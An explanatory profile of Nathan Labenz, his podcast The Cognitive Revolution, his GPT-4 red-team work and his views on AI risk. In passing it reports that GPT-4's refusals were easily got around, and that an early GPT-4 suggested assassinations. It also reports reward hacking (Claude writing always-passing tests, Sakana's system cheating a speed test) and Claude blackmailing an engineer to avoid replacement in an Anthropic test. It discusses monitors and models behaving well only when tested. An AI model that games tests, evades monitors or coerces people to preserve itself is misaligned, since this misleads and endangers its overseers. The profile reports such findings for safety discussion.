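# The Cognitive Revolution: Nathan Labenz's podcast on AI capabilities and safety

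## Who makes the podcast, who owns its network and who listens

*The Cognitive Revolution* is an interview podcast about artificial intelligence. Nathan Labenz, an American technology entrepreneur, started it in February 2023 with the investor Erik Torenberg and now hosts it. Most guests build or study AI systems, and Labenz asks them what current systems can do, what may come next and how dangerous it could be. A typical episode lasts more than an hour and a half.

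Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI at least as capable as people at almost all cognitive work. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, and to avoid harm. A red team is a group that looks for a system's faults and dangers before its release. Labenz served on one for GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, before the podcast began.

### From Waymark to the first episodes

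Labenz was reading about AI long before working on it. In the podcast's second episode, *The Upside and Downside Case for AI*, Labenz dated the interest to about 2007 and the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on how AI could go catastrophically wrong for humanity. Labenz found the arguments compelling but highly speculative, and came to think of the danger as similar to an asteroid strike, unlikely but bad enough that a few people should specialise in watching for it. Safety research at the time was heavily mathematical, and Labenz left it to others, doubting that the necessary mathematics was within reach.

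Labenz studied chemistry at Harvard and graduated in 2006, according to the speaker biography in Startup Grind's *Nathan Labenz (Stik.com)*. The Cognitive Revolution's *About* page mentions "a background in philosophy", which need not mean a degree. In 2010 Labenz and a Harvard classmate, Jay Gierak, founded Stik, according to Model D's *Stik expands staff to 25 as it preps for new product launch*. Stik ran a reviews website for local professionals and moved from Silicon Valley to Detroit in 2012. It later became Social Proof Marketing and then Waymark, according to Xconomy's *How 3 Detroit Founders Built Tech Startups Despite City’s Bankruptcy* (2019). Some sources, including the podcast's page, call Labenz the founder of Waymark and others the co-founder, probably because Waymark grew out of a company Labenz co-founded.

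Waymark sold a browser tool for making video advertisements. Labenz said in Xconomy's *Facebook Rule Change Inspires New Path for Video Ad Startup Waymark* that the tool was meant for the 98 percent of businesses with no production staff of their own. He said in the podcast's second episode that the tool became about as easy to use as a web form, but customers still got stuck because they did not know what they wanted to say. Further improvements to the interface would not fix that, but GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, offered a way to supply the missing ideas.

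Labenz, then chief executive, put the team to work on AI for about six months, stopping almost everything else at the company and cancelling board meetings. The AI work began to produce results, but neglected work in the rest of the business piled up. Labenz had to choose between running the company and continuing with AI, and went full time on AI after promoting the chief operating officer, who also led the product, to chief executive.

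The podcast grew out of that change of job. Torenberg credited Labenz with the name, which draws a comparison with the industrial revolution. Labenz argued that people once did physical work with muscles fuelled by grain, then with machines fuelled by coal, and would now hand over more and more cognitive work in the same way. He had also considered computers, mobile phones and electricity as parallels, but thought even electricity was too small.

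The comparison was also a reason to interview so many people. James Watt, working on an early steam engine, could not have described the society it would lead to, and Labenz thought the inventors of AI were not much better able to predict its effects. The plan was therefore to talk to people "already living in the future", who were building with the newest tools and each had an ambitious idea for one part of life, and then to put those parts together. An early example was the chief executive of Replika, a company that makes virtual friends. Labenz expected most such products to start reaching the public within one or two years.

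Torenberg's model was Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast that explains the news and why it matters, and stages debates. The Cognitive Revolution's newsletter launched with a promise of similar coverage, including "surfacing different opinions in the space" and following them as they changed.

### Turpentine and Andreessen Horowitz

The show is older than its network, Turpentine, which Torenberg launched in June 2023 after helping to build several technology businesses and communities, including the product-discovery site Product Hunt. Torenberg's *Introducing Turpentine* listed *The Cognitive Revolution* among the network's first three shows, with *Moment of Zen* and *Upstream*. In *Turpentine's newest VC podcast*, he later gave the network's launch date as 1 June, about a week before the public announcement.

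Torenberg described the network as "decisively pro-tech". Turpentine offered to do the rest for busy specialists who brought a show or an idea for one. The October 2023 credits in The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Engineers, Pendants, and Competition Between OpenAI and Developers* are consistent with that offer, as they name a producer, an editor and two executive producers, and direct potential sponsors to a Turpentine address.

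The launch announcement also helps to explain the later sale. In it, Torenberg wrote that a media company can generate cash while gathering intelligence about people and companies that is useful for hiring and investing. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm known as a16z, had a similar idea. On 21 April 2025, Andreessen and Torenberg (2025) announced in *Introducing Erik Torenberg* that the firm was buying Turpentine and making Torenberg a general partner. They wrote that a16z had sometimes called itself "a media company that monetizes via investing". The two sides already knew each other well. The firm had backed Product Hunt in 2014, and Amelia Salyers, who launched Turpentine with Torenberg, had helped to run a16z's editorial work and podcasts.

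It is unclear how the purchase affected *The Cognitive Revolution*. Torenberg wrote in *Joining a16z* that "the shows will continue" and that hosts would have more resources. Neither announcement mentions the podcast by name or explains whether Turpentine owned its hosts' shows or only produced them and sold the advertising. a16z owns the network, but the announcements don't establish who owns the podcast.

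The show's feed still named Turpentine in June 2026, when My Podcast Data's *The Cognitive Revolution* recorded its contents. But the same description calls the podcast "biweekly" and gives it two hosts, which were both long out of date, so the mention of Turpentine may be old text too.

Torenberg stopped co-hosting regularly early in the podcast's run, though no date was announced. Episode descriptions from September and October 2023 name only Labenz with guests such as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, and the credits list Torenberg as an executive producer. This was about eighteen months before the sale, so Torenberg's job at a16z cannot have been the cause. Torenberg now both invests for the firm and runs its marketing and "ecosystem" teams, according to a16z's *Why Everything Is About to Get 10x Bigger*, and often appears on the firm's podcast.

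### Episodes and sponsors

The founders promised a weekly show and soon published more often. Ivy.fm, a podcast directory, listed 323 episodes by 25 February 2026, with an average length of 1 hour 37 minutes. My Podcast Data reported 352 in June and a pace of one every four days. At Ivy.fm's average length, 352 episodes total roughly 570 hours.

Besides Labenz's interviews, the feed includes cross-posts, which are episodes recorded for another show and also released on this one. Rephonic's *The Cognitive Revolution* lists two close together: a *ChinaTalk* interview with Zixuan Li of the Chinese AI company Z.ai, and a *Doom Debates* argument between Max Tegmark and Dean Ball over whether to ban superintelligence. The podcast's website publishes full transcripts with speaker names and timestamps, so it is fairly easy to check what someone said without listening to the audio.

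Advertising has paid for the show since its first month. Omneky, which uses AI to generate advertisements, sponsored the second episode and was still advertising in August 2024. Shopify and the accounting-software company NetSuite joined in 2023. The 2024 sponsors included Oracle, the search company Brave, the software firm WorkOS and 80,000 Hours, which gives free career advice to people who want to work on global problems, including AI. The 2026 sponsors included Anthropic's Claude and Google's NotebookLM, both made by companies the show covers.

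One listener review on Rephonic complains that there seem to be "more sponsors than content". The chapter list of a 90-minute episode from 30 August 2024 shows five sponsors in three breaks, all within the first 37 minutes and taking up about five minutes in total. The review was written after that episode, and the number of advertisements may have grown in between.

### AI:AM, the live morning show

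In 2026 Labenz began a second programme, AI:AM (also written *AI in the AM*), with Prakash Narayanan, a former investment banker who now builds AI software. PodRocket's *The Cognitive Revolution* shows an AI:AM special in the podcast's feed that April. Its guests included the founders of Andon Labs, who had put an AI system in charge of a San Francisco shop. By June the new show had its own feed. Apple Podcasts' *AI:AM* lists live editions on most weekdays that month, each more than two hours long and usually with two or three guests.

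On AI:AM's website, *The room AI is built in. On the record*, the hosts say that Narayanan "leans toward deployment" and its economic benefits, while Labenz leans towards research, safety and the risks of rapid progress. They call the show independent and offer one sponsorship per episode, which they read out themselves.

AI also does part of the production. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM Highlights*, from July 2026, Narayanan built the studio software by describing it to an AI system, which wrote the code. AI tools choose, script and assemble the highlights that go out on the podcast, and a clone of Labenz's voice narrates them. In the second episode, Torenberg had asked when AI would replace the two hosts and whether the audience would notice. Labenz answered by citing news from the night before about a service that would copy anyone's voice for $22 a month.

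The arrangement has failed visibly at least once. According to the notes to The Cognitive Revolution's *AI in the AM* (2026), a highlights episode from August, the narration is only for orientation and every verdict comes from a host or a guest. The notes also correct an error in the narration, which had described researchers stopping a melanoma trial early because withholding the treatment had become unethical. The results actually came from a planned interim analysis, and the trial was continuing.

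That episode covered a relaunch that consisted of four live mornings, from 17 to 20 August 2026, with nine guests. It is unclear whether the show has kept to that schedule since.

### The audience

On 21 June 2026, My Podcast Data listed the podcast at number 65 in Apple's technology chart in Canada, 71 in Britain, 74 in Germany and 90 in the United States. Its position changes quickly. It was at 95 in Britain two days earlier, and an undated snapshot on Rephonic puts it at 228 in Canada. A position in the sixties to nineties of a national technology chart suggests a solid specialist show, but it doesn't show how many people listen.

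The main source for audience figures is BuySellAds' *The Cognitive Revolution Podcast*, an undated sales listing for advertisers. It claims more than 500,000 downloads a month and more than 34,000 YouTube subscribers. At seven or eight episodes a month, that would be at most about 70,000 downloads for each new episode, and fewer in practice because some downloads are of older episodes. Downloads also don't measure the number of listeners, because podcast apps fetch episodes automatically and one person may use several devices.

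The BuySellAds listing also describes the audience as 88% male, with 58% aged between 28 and 44 and 42% with household incomes above $200,000. It puts 55% of viewers in the United States, but does not explain how any of these figures were measured. The description agrees with The Cognitive Revolution's *Sponsor Our Show*, which tells advertisers to expect founders, investors, executives and "high net-worth individuals". Both pages exist to sell advertising, so their agreement is weak evidence that the description is accurate.

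The sponsorship page also quotes admirers. In January 2024, Chris Anderson, a former editor of *Wired*, named the podcast as one of three "gold standards" among AI shows whose hosts have technical expertise. Others have a stake in what they praise. Sébastien Bubeck, for example, then at Microsoft Research, recommended an episode with guests from his own team.

The best sign of the show's standing among people who work with AI is a September 2023 survey by Barr Yaron of the venture capital firm Amplify Partners. It covered AI engineers, the developers who build products on top of existing models. Yaron wrote in *We're running a survey about AI engineering* that the aim was to learn which models and tools they used and where they kept up to date. The survey drew 841 responses, and *The Cognitive Revolution*, then about seven months old, reportedly came third among podcasts. The respondents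 volunteered by answering an open invitation, and more than half worked at companies that sell software as an online service. The result is therefore evidence about software builders in 2023, and weak evidence of how many researchers or policymakers listen or of the show's current audience.

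## Labenz's testing of GPT-4 and the idea of an AI scout

Labenz first used GPT-4 in August 2022, more than six months before its public release. Two months of testing followed, and his idea of an AI scout came out of them. Most of what is known about those months comes from Labenz himself. He described the tests in The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*, two weeks after the model's launch in March 2023, but said there only that the programme eventually "wound down". In fact OpenAI had removed him from it. Labenz first told that part in November 2023, in an episode of the podcast and in Labenz's essay *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*

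### Two months with an unreleased model

OpenAI gave Waymark, a small customer with a record of useful feedback, an early preview of an unnamed new model. Labenz received the email at about midnight and stayed up testing the model. Within two days, he told OpenAI that the model's importance could not be overstated.

OpenAI's staff seemed less sure of the model than Labenz was. In a customer interview they asked whether it might be useful for knowledge work, and he replied that he already preferred it to going to the doctor. They said earlier models had also looked important to them but had made less difference than expected. Puzzled, Labenz asked whether there was a safety review he could join, and OpenAI invited him to its red team.

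By Labenz's account, the red team had about 30 participants, of whom half were engaged and few knew how to get good results from a language model. OpenAI gave them little guidance. Labenz, who had recently handed over the running of Waymark, says he worked 80 hours a week for two months without pay, and for a while wrote about half of the posts in the team's channel. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) thanks 41 outside testers by name, including Labenz, so the team may have grown after he left, or his estimate may have been low. No outside source confirms his hours or his opinion of the other testers.

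Many of his tests recreated real appointments from his past. The model played the doctor, dentist or immigration lawyer and Labenz played himself, so he could compare its advice with what the professional had told him. In one test he described a lump of white material that an eccentric dentist had once stuck to the back of a tooth. The model replied that this did not sound like standard practice, and that dentists often harden such material with ultraviolet light, which Labenz then remembered happening. It recommended nearly the same treatment that a second dentist had given him.

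OpenAI had told the testers not to run benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions, so Labenz entered individual questions by hand. At least twice in those two months, a new paper reported something AI could not do, and he found the unreleased model could do it.

Labenz described GPT-4 as "human-level, but not human-like". He concluded that it was better than the average person at most tasks and close to experts on routine ones, where an accepted right answer exists, but that it made no discoveries. For example, it could write the code to have a remote laboratory synthesise a chemical, but it could not find a new cancer drug.

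Labenz also wanted to know whether the model could get out of control. One limit was its working memory, which held roughly 45 minutes of conversation. To get around this, he built a program that let GPT-4 run code, search the web and pass parts of a task to fresh copies of itself. GPT-4 understood the setup at once but made simple mistakes. Labenz asked it whether Queen Elizabeth II was still alive; she had died that September, after the model's training data ended. It found the right web pages, but wrote code that looked for one exact phrase in a headline. When the code didn't find the phrase, GPT-4 concluded that she was alive, and a checking step that Labenz had added approved the answer. Failures like this persuaded him that GPT-4 was not yet capable enough to be a danger on its own.

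### Why the early version would help with anything

The first version of GPT-4 Labenz tested attempted whatever he asked. It produced racist material and helped plan attacks. When he posed as someone desperate to slow AI down, it eventually suggested assassinating leading figures in the field, and gave names and reasons.

Labenz attributed this behaviour to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method OpenAI had used to train the model. In RLHF, people score a model's answers, and training then adjusts the model towards answers that would score higher. People usually give the best score to the answer that provides what they asked for, so the model learns to do what people ask. Labenz told Torenberg in the November 2023 episode, in a part that the 80,000 Hours podcast later replayed, that nothing in this process separates good requests from bad ones. The result is a purely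 helpful model, one that tries to satisfy any request.

A developer has to train a model to refuse separately, by rewarding it for turning down harmful requests, and someone has to decide which requests count as harmful. This training adds nothing to the model's abilities, so a company can have a very capable model long before it has a well-behaved one. OpenAI did not tell the testers how it had trained GPT-4, so part of this explanation is Labenz's inference.

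Labenz later went back to some older models and found that they would answer the same sort of question, but too poorly to help anyone. The fault already existed, but it began to matter as models became more capable. Labenz thinks the public has largely missed this because most people have only used models already trained to refuse. They notice when a model refuses something harmless, but have never seen how it would behave without that training.

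### Safe to release, with a warning about the next model

Late in the project, OpenAI supplied a version that it expected to refuse requests in all the unsafe categories. It refused harmful requests that Labenz put plainly, but within minutes he found simple changes that got around the refusals. OpenAI's staff said at first that they could not reproduce the problem, and Labenz replied with screenshots.

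He nevertheless told OpenAI that he supported releasing GPT-4. He thought that without safeguards it might harm a user or help someone do something terrible, but that it could not cause a catastrophe. In the March 2023 episode he said that the Alignment Research Center, a group specialising in such questions, had done better work than his own and had stronger reasons to believe that the model would not get out of control.

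Labenz was worried about the models that would follow GPT-4. OpenAI was producing a new generation about every 18 months, each much more capable than the last, and he had seen no sign that its methods of control were improving as fast. He warned that without progress on safety, the next generation might be too dangerous to release. He asked whether OpenAI had set conditions for releasing GPT-4 and what it would do if later models could not be controlled. Staff said they had a plan but could not discuss it.

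I think the first half of this verdict had better evidence behind it, because it was based on weeks of direct testing and agreed with the work of a specialist group. The second half was a judgement about a trend, which Labenz made after seeing three or four early versions of one model and while knowing almost nothing about the company's other safety work.

### The board member and the removal

Labenz told the red-team staff that they were putting him in an uncomfortable position and that he felt obliged to tell someone more senior. The staff neither encouraged nor forbade this. He consulted a few friends in AI safety, who had heard only rumours about GPT-4. They advised him to approach the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI, because some of its members had joined out of concern for safety, and they put him in touch with one of those members.

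Labenz had expected to compare notes, but the board member had never used GPT-4. The board member had seen a demonstration, had heard that the model was good, and was confident of getting access if needed. Labenz had been using it for two months as a customer. He urged the board member to try it and to investigate the gap between what the model could do and how well OpenAI could control it. The board member thanked him and promised to look into it.

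Soon afterwards the red-team staff called Labenz and ended his participation, because they had learned from another tester that he had been talking to people outside OpenAI. Labenz believes this tester was also worried about safety, and feared that news of such a capable model would speed up the race to build more. The board member then wrote that, according to the OpenAI team, Labenz was guilty of "indiscretions", and that the matter would now stay inside the company.

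OpenAI does not seem to have published its own account of these events, so its side is known only through Labenz. Labenz had described an unreleased product to outsiders, and OpenAI might argue that most companies would remove a tester for that. The message to the board member is harder to defend, if Labenz reports it accurately, because it discredited someone who was raising a safety concern with the people responsible for oversight.

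Labenz considered going to the press or a member of Congress but decided to wait. Weeks later OpenAI launched ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, a weaker model than the one he had tested. He tried his old red-team tests on the first day and found the safeguards far from perfect but much better than before. He took this to mean that OpenAI was testing its safety methods on a less capable system first, and wrote to say how glad he was. When he later urged the company to tell its testers more, it replied that it had learned a lot and would do some things differently. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's safety report on a later model, names more than 50 outside red teamers, so the programme at least grew.

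By November 2023 Labenz credited OpenAI with "an impressive balance" between spreading the technology and investing in long-term safety. He cited Altman's public statements about the risk of catastrophe, OpenAI's promise to let outsiders audit its models, and its Superalignment team, which was to receive 20% of the company's computing power to work out how to control much more capable AI. But he complained that requests for a type of online fraud he had reported as a red teamer had worked on every version of GPT-4 for a year, and that the newest version refused only the most blatant ones.

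Much of that credit was for commitments, and one of the largest, the Superalignment team, did not last. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified in 2026 that the company had decided to disband the team, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

### What the story explains about Altman's dismissal

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board gave no details. Labenz recorded his account four days later, according to the episode's page, and released it the next day. He had withheld the story partly because he feared damaging his relationship with OpenAI, whose website featured Waymark.

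Labenz did not think he had caused the dismissal. He said his complaint had at most "planted a seed". He had seen that one board member had not used GPT-4 two months after some customers had. He inferred that nobody had made clear to that person how important the model was, and he offered this as one example of the poor communication the board might have had in mind.

Labenz had found that even the staff who worked on GPT-4 were unsure how much it would matter. If they were underestimating it, Altman may not have hidden anything from the board. Labenz also blamed the board member for not bothering to try the model. He admitted that he had gone over their conversation so often that his memory of it might be slightly corrupted. He has not named the board member, so outsiders cannot check his account.

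Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours replayed about an hour of the episode on his show that December. He cautioned that nearly everyone involved had insisted the conflict was not about any specific disagreement over safety or strategy, which was "in some tension" with Labenz's explanation. He still thought it plausible that the board doubted whether OpenAI's leaders were treating their work with enough seriousness or integrity.

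Later evidence supports Labenz on the narrower point that the board was badly informed. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, said in a 2024 interview that the board had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024). She repeated this in testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026. She had not been surprised, because she was used to the board not being very informed (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026).

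Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" for the dismissal. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that she described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Another director, Tasha McCauley, testified to "real doubts" about whether the board could trust what Altman told it. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and also a director, confirmed writing a memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Altman denied being dishonest. Sutskever had backed Altman's return within days, and later explained that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed.

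Labenz guessed that several directors had doubted Altman for some time and acted once Sutskever gave them a majority. He was right that Sutskever was decisive, but Toner said the process began when Sutskever came to her with his concerns. *The Optimist*, a book about Altman, describes Sutskever and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, as the ones who started it, according to Transformer's *Book Review*. Murati complained in testimony that Altman told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Labenz also suspected, more tentatively, that a recent technical breakthrough had alarmed Sutskever, but nothing in this testimony supports that.

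The board did have some safety concerns. The deployment of GPT-4 in India was one of its "red flags", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Musk's lawyers also contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. Labenz had mentioned that release in 2023 as a possible last straw, though he disliked speculating at that level. Even if the lawyers' contention is true, Wiblin's caution mostly holds, because the complaint would be that Altman misled people about a safety procedure, not that the two sides disagreed about how fast to go.

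### The AI scout

Labenz says the idea of an AI scout took shape during the red-team work. A scout explores the whole of AI first-hand and reports what they find, without taking sides. GPT-4 could do so many things, and failed in such odd ways, that he thought OpenAI needed people to examine it from as many angles as possible. He decided to tell the company exactly what he saw, whether or not it had asked for that.

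The argument against serving a camp is that the models are uneven. The same system may match a doctor in one conversation and fall for a childish trick in the next, so anyone can find examples to support their position. Labenz complained that well-known commentators shared supposed failures of GPT-4 without checking them, and that he could not reproduce some of them.

Labenz told Wiblin that he had avoided major blind spots through 2022 and perhaps into early 2023. By late 2023 the number of new AI papers each month had nearly doubled in a year, after several earlier doublings, and he no longer thought anyone could keep up with the whole field. He still wanted more people to try, and had begun to wonder whether an organisation could produce a more definitive account of what was happening. He regarded Ethan Mollick, who studies how AI affects productivity, as a fellow scout.

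His November 2023 essay proposed two ways to make such work easier. He suggested that developers of the very largest models could keep their training methods secret but should have to let the public test those models during training. He also wanted governments to make sure that companies can't cut testers off for reporting concerns. His own year of silence is a good argument for the second proposal, because he was committed to reporting what he saw but held back an important part of it, partly because his company depended on OpenAI's goodwill.

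Labenz puts the idea into practice in a lecture series called the AI Scouting Report. In the first part, from 2023, he sets out to teach the equivalent of an American high-school Advanced Placement course (roughly first-year university level) in 90 minutes. He explains how data, computing power and algorithms combine to produce a model and what happens as models grow, and ends with the abilities that developers still find hard to predict. He also draws on the podcast's interviews, including one about Google's medical model Med-PaLM.

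Labenz has since adapted the lecture for particular audiences. He gave one *AI Scouting Report* to a group of retail investors as a fast overview of the fundamentals and the current state of the field. He gave another to students on a law and AI certificate course at UC Law San Francisco, which included discussion of companies' AI strategies and how to regulate bad actors.

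## Labenz's case for fast adoption and caution about AGI, and its critics

In *Is AI Stalling Out*, an October 2025 conversation with Torenberg on The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz summed up his view of what people should do with AI as "adoption accelerationist, hyperscaling pauser". Accelerationists think people should develop and adopt AI as fast as possible, but Labenz agrees only about adoption. He would have liked the companies to pause hyperscaling, which means training ever larger models on ever more computing power. He called the phrase an old mantra and said he had been using it less.

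### Using the AI that already exists

Labenz told Torenberg that if progress stopped that day, existing models could automate 50 to 80% of work within five to ten years. Automation would be slow because much of what workers know is not written down and so is missing from training data. Someone would have to sit with them, ask why they treated one case differently from another, and then further train a model for that one job. Labenz partly wishes for this future because it would give people time to adapt. He said he had been helping a company whose AI system audits scanned and handwritten government forms. By his account, the system far outperformed the people doing the job and won a state contract covering about a million transactions a year. He did not name the company, so outsiders cannot check the comparison.

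Self-driving cars are another of his examples. In 2023 he cited a study by the driverless taxi company Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re that compared insurance claims for Waymo's cars and human drivers. Over 3.8 million miles with nobody at the wheel, Waymo's cars led to no bodily injury claims, against 1.11 per million miles for human drivers. They led to 0.78 property damage claims per million miles, against 3.26. Human drivers would have produced only about four injury claims over that distance, so the sample was small for comparing injuries and far too small to measure deaths. When Senator Josh Hawley proposed banning self-driving cars in 2025, Labenz replied that it would be hard to defend 30,000 American road deaths a year to protect incomes. That assumes driverless cars would prevent nearly all of those deaths. He also admitted there was no great plan for the roughly five million Americans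 who drive for a living.

Labenz recommends using AI for second opinions in medicine. GPT-4 impressed him in his red-team tests, and by early 2026, after months of intensive use, he rated the newest models as good as attending physicians, the senior doctors in an American hospital. His evidence is largely personal experience, but using AI for a second opinion is fairly easy to justify because the patient still has the doctor's opinion. He would oppose a law that stopped ChatGPT from giving medical advice, and regards such laws as professions protecting themselves.

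### Why AGI is different

Labenz argued in his 2023 interviews that a system able to do science and pursue open-ended goals would differ in kind from these tools, and that no one should assume companies ought to build one. He returned to the point in *Success without Dignity*, an interview that The Cognitive Revolution released on 1 April 2026. Two Yale students, Owen Zhang and Will Sanok Dufallo, had recorded it that February for their own podcast. Labenz told them he would be glad if AI stalled once it could finish a month's or a quarter's work in a day but could not plan over decades, because people would get much of the benefit with less risk of losing control.

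Labenz's main argument for worrying is that humans drove many other species to extinction, often by accident while hunting for food, and a more capable kind of mind could do the same to humans without any hostility. He knows of no law of nature that would prevent it. He doesn't claim that this will happen, but he thinks the possibility is serious enough to act on, and that the worst mistake would be to assume the problem will resolve itself.

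Marc Andreessen, whose firm owns the podcast's network, rejects Labenz's caution about AGI. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he argued that AI is computer code that people build, own and control. He called the fear that it will decide to kill people a "category error", because AI, unlike animals, did not evolve to fight for survival. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, from the same year, he wrote that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that allowing deaths AI could have prevented is "a form of murder".

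Labenz uses much the same argument about lives when he defends self-driving cars. He disagrees with Andreessen about whether code that people control can acquire dangerous behaviour, and cites experiments as evidence. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, can produce reward hacking, where the model earns the reward without doing the intended job. Claude, for example, sometimes wrote software tests that always passed. In an Anthropic test, Claude found evidence of an affair in an engineer's email and used it for blackmail, to avoid being replaced by a less ethical model. Labenz thinks people dismiss such results too quickly because researchers arranged the situation. He expects some of those situations to occur naturally when AI has a billion users. The experiments show that harmful strategies can appear without an evolved instinct for survival, though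 they don't show that AI will try to kill anyone.

### Three reasons for more hope

In the introduction to the April 2026 episode, Labenz wrote that "the singularity is near", meaning roughly that AI will soon change the world faster than anyone can predict. He told the students that AI was clearly approaching the point where it would be better than the vast majority of people at almost all cognitive work. He also said he had become somewhat more optimistic, for three reasons.

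Labenz expects several companies to have systems of similar strength, because the most powerful models still take massive resources to train. Better algorithms make a given level of capability cheaper to reach, but the highest level remains very expensive. He thinks these systems can watch each other, and that a single system is less likely to get far ahead of the rest. He borrowed an analogy from Mark Zuckerberg, who had said that Meta keeps spammers broadly under control because it has far more computing power than they do.

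This protection may not last long for any given model. Once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, others can run it without paying to train it. Labenz had told Torenberg six months earlier that the best Chinese open models were clearly better than anything on sale a year before. By that estimate, the cost of training limits a dangerous ability to a few developers for about a year.

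He also considers the three leading companies "at least reasonably responsible actors", though this is a relative judgement and he has some reservations. In 2025 he said he had lost a little trust in Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, because Amodei's statements about risk had begun to look strategic to him. In the April episode he noted that Anthropic had just dropped earlier commitments to pause development in certain circumstances.

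The remaining reason is that alignment methods work better than he expected. When Labenz began reading Yudkowsky in 2007, he understood the fear to be that an AI would never grasp anything as complicated as human values. He now thinks Claude is probably more ethical than the average person, and would sooner give access to his email to Claude than to a human assistant he had interviewed a couple of times. Sanok Dufallo objected that a model can understand values without pursuing them. Companies now use reinforcement learning to make models pursue goals, and nobody knows how to write a reward that captures everything people want. Labenz called this a pretty good argument and did not try to refute it. He said he had started with little optimism and that there were still more questions than answers.

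### What 10 to 90% means

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Labenz usually gives his as 10 to 90%. Even the low end is significant, since a 10% chance of catastrophe would justify very large precautions, and the high end still leaves some chance that things go well. The range does not specify a time frame and is not a statistical confidence interval.

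Labenz explained the range more fully in The Cognitive Revolution's *AI News Crossover*, a 2025 conversation with Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*. He said that he had no idea of the true figure but put most of the weight towards the low end, partly because Amodei had estimated about 20%. The range is also wide because the outcome depends on choices that people have yet to make. A friend had advised him to worry less about the exact figure and more about how far people could change it. He believes that developing AI carries some risk whatever anyone does, but that a military race between superpowers might multiply that risk by ten.

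Such a wide range can't show changes in Labenz's view. He gave the same figures in 2025 and 2026, although he says he became more optimistic over those years. To choose between policies, he would still need something like a weighted average. Weighting the range equally gives 50%, which is Shapira's own estimate, while Labenz's weighting gives a lower figure.

Shapira, who did not think Labenz's range was unreasonable, complained that someone could listen to ten episodes of *The Cognitive Revolution* without learning that its host thought the risk was this high. He asked whether Labenz should say so more explicitly. Labenz answered that he tried to be sincere about both his enthusiasm and his fear. He conceded that he was unemotional by temperament and a little afraid of being wrong, and that he might have grown too used to the danger.

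He also distinguished what he considers possible from what he can credibly warn people about. He preferred to warn about documented failures, such as one at the AI company Sakana. The company had announced a system for writing much faster code, but the system had found a way to cheat the company's speed test. Labenz expected to sound more alarmed as such cases accumulated. In his introduction to the crossover, he said he now mentioned the stakes in every episode, so Shapira largely persuaded him on this point.

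### Defence in depth

Labenz often asks guests whether anyone is working on a safety method that could "really work", so that he could stop worrying. He has not heard of one. The alternative is defence in depth, or relying on several imperfect safeguards together. Developers train a model to misbehave as rarely as possible, monitor its output to catch most of the remaining misbehaviour, and ban users who try to misuse it. The company Goodfire is developing ways to see and influence what a model learns at each step of training. Redwood Research works on what it calls AI control, which means getting useful work out of a model while assuming that it may be hostile.

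Other layers limit the damage if a model does misbehave. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires, could prevent some kinds of hacking. Stocks of protective equipment, wastewater testing for new diseases, and vaccines that scientists can redesign in days would help against an engineered pandemic.

If a model attempts something harmful in one task out of 10,000, a rate Labenz used as an illustration, and a monitor catches 90% of the attempts, one task in 100,000 ends in harm. A second monitor of the same quality reduces that to one in a million, or 1,000 cases a day if people run a billion tasks a day. This holds only if the second monitor catches 90% of the attempts that the first one missed. Two monitors built on similar models may miss the same attempts, and a model that recognises tests may behave well only during them.

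Even if the safeguards work, Labenz expects "some crazy bad things" to happen. The strategy suits frequent, small failures, because society can recover and learn from them. It is much less reassuring to people who expect a single system to become far more powerful than everything else, because society might not recover from that system's first serious failure. Labenz replies that nobody seems close to building such a system. He also worries about a slower danger, gradual disempowerment, in which many AI systems keep each other in balance but leave no place for people. The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM #4* (June 2026) returned to that problem.

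### Can useful AI be kept separate from general AI?

The case for fast adoption and slow scaling is easiest to defend if the benefits come from specialised systems. Labenz gives the good example of new antibiotics that a group at MIT designed with AI models built for biology. The drugs work against drug-resistant bacteria by a new mechanism, and the models were far from general intelligence.

But Labenz also expects the separation to disappear. Companies first built separate models for text and images, then combined them into single models that handle both. He thinks the same will happen with models for biology, materials and robotics. He told Torenberg that a general model with a "sixth sense" for possible new materials would look "kind of like super intelligence". Some of his favourite scientific results have already come from general models. Google's AI co-scientist, built on its Gemini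 model, proposed the correct answer to a virology problem before the scientists who had solved it published their result.

A ban on general models would therefore have prevented some of the benefits Labenz wants, as Andreessen would point out. Labenz's more recent distinction, between systems that finish a long task and systems that set their own goals for decades, is easier to defend but hard to enforce, because the companies want AI that can do their research for them, which requires increasing independence. Labenz wants governments to leave medical advice and self-driving cars alone and concentrate on the companies' most extreme experiments. He opposes nationalisation because he trusts the heads of the leading companies more than the current US government.

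### Is progress slowing?

The October 2025 conversation, which a16z posted as Labenz and Torenberg's *Is AI Slowing Down* (2025), was a reply to the writer Cal Newport. Newport had argued that progress on language models had stalled and that GPT-5 was not much better than GPT-4. Labenz shared Newport's worry that students use AI to avoid thinking, but said this was a separate question from whether the models were improving.

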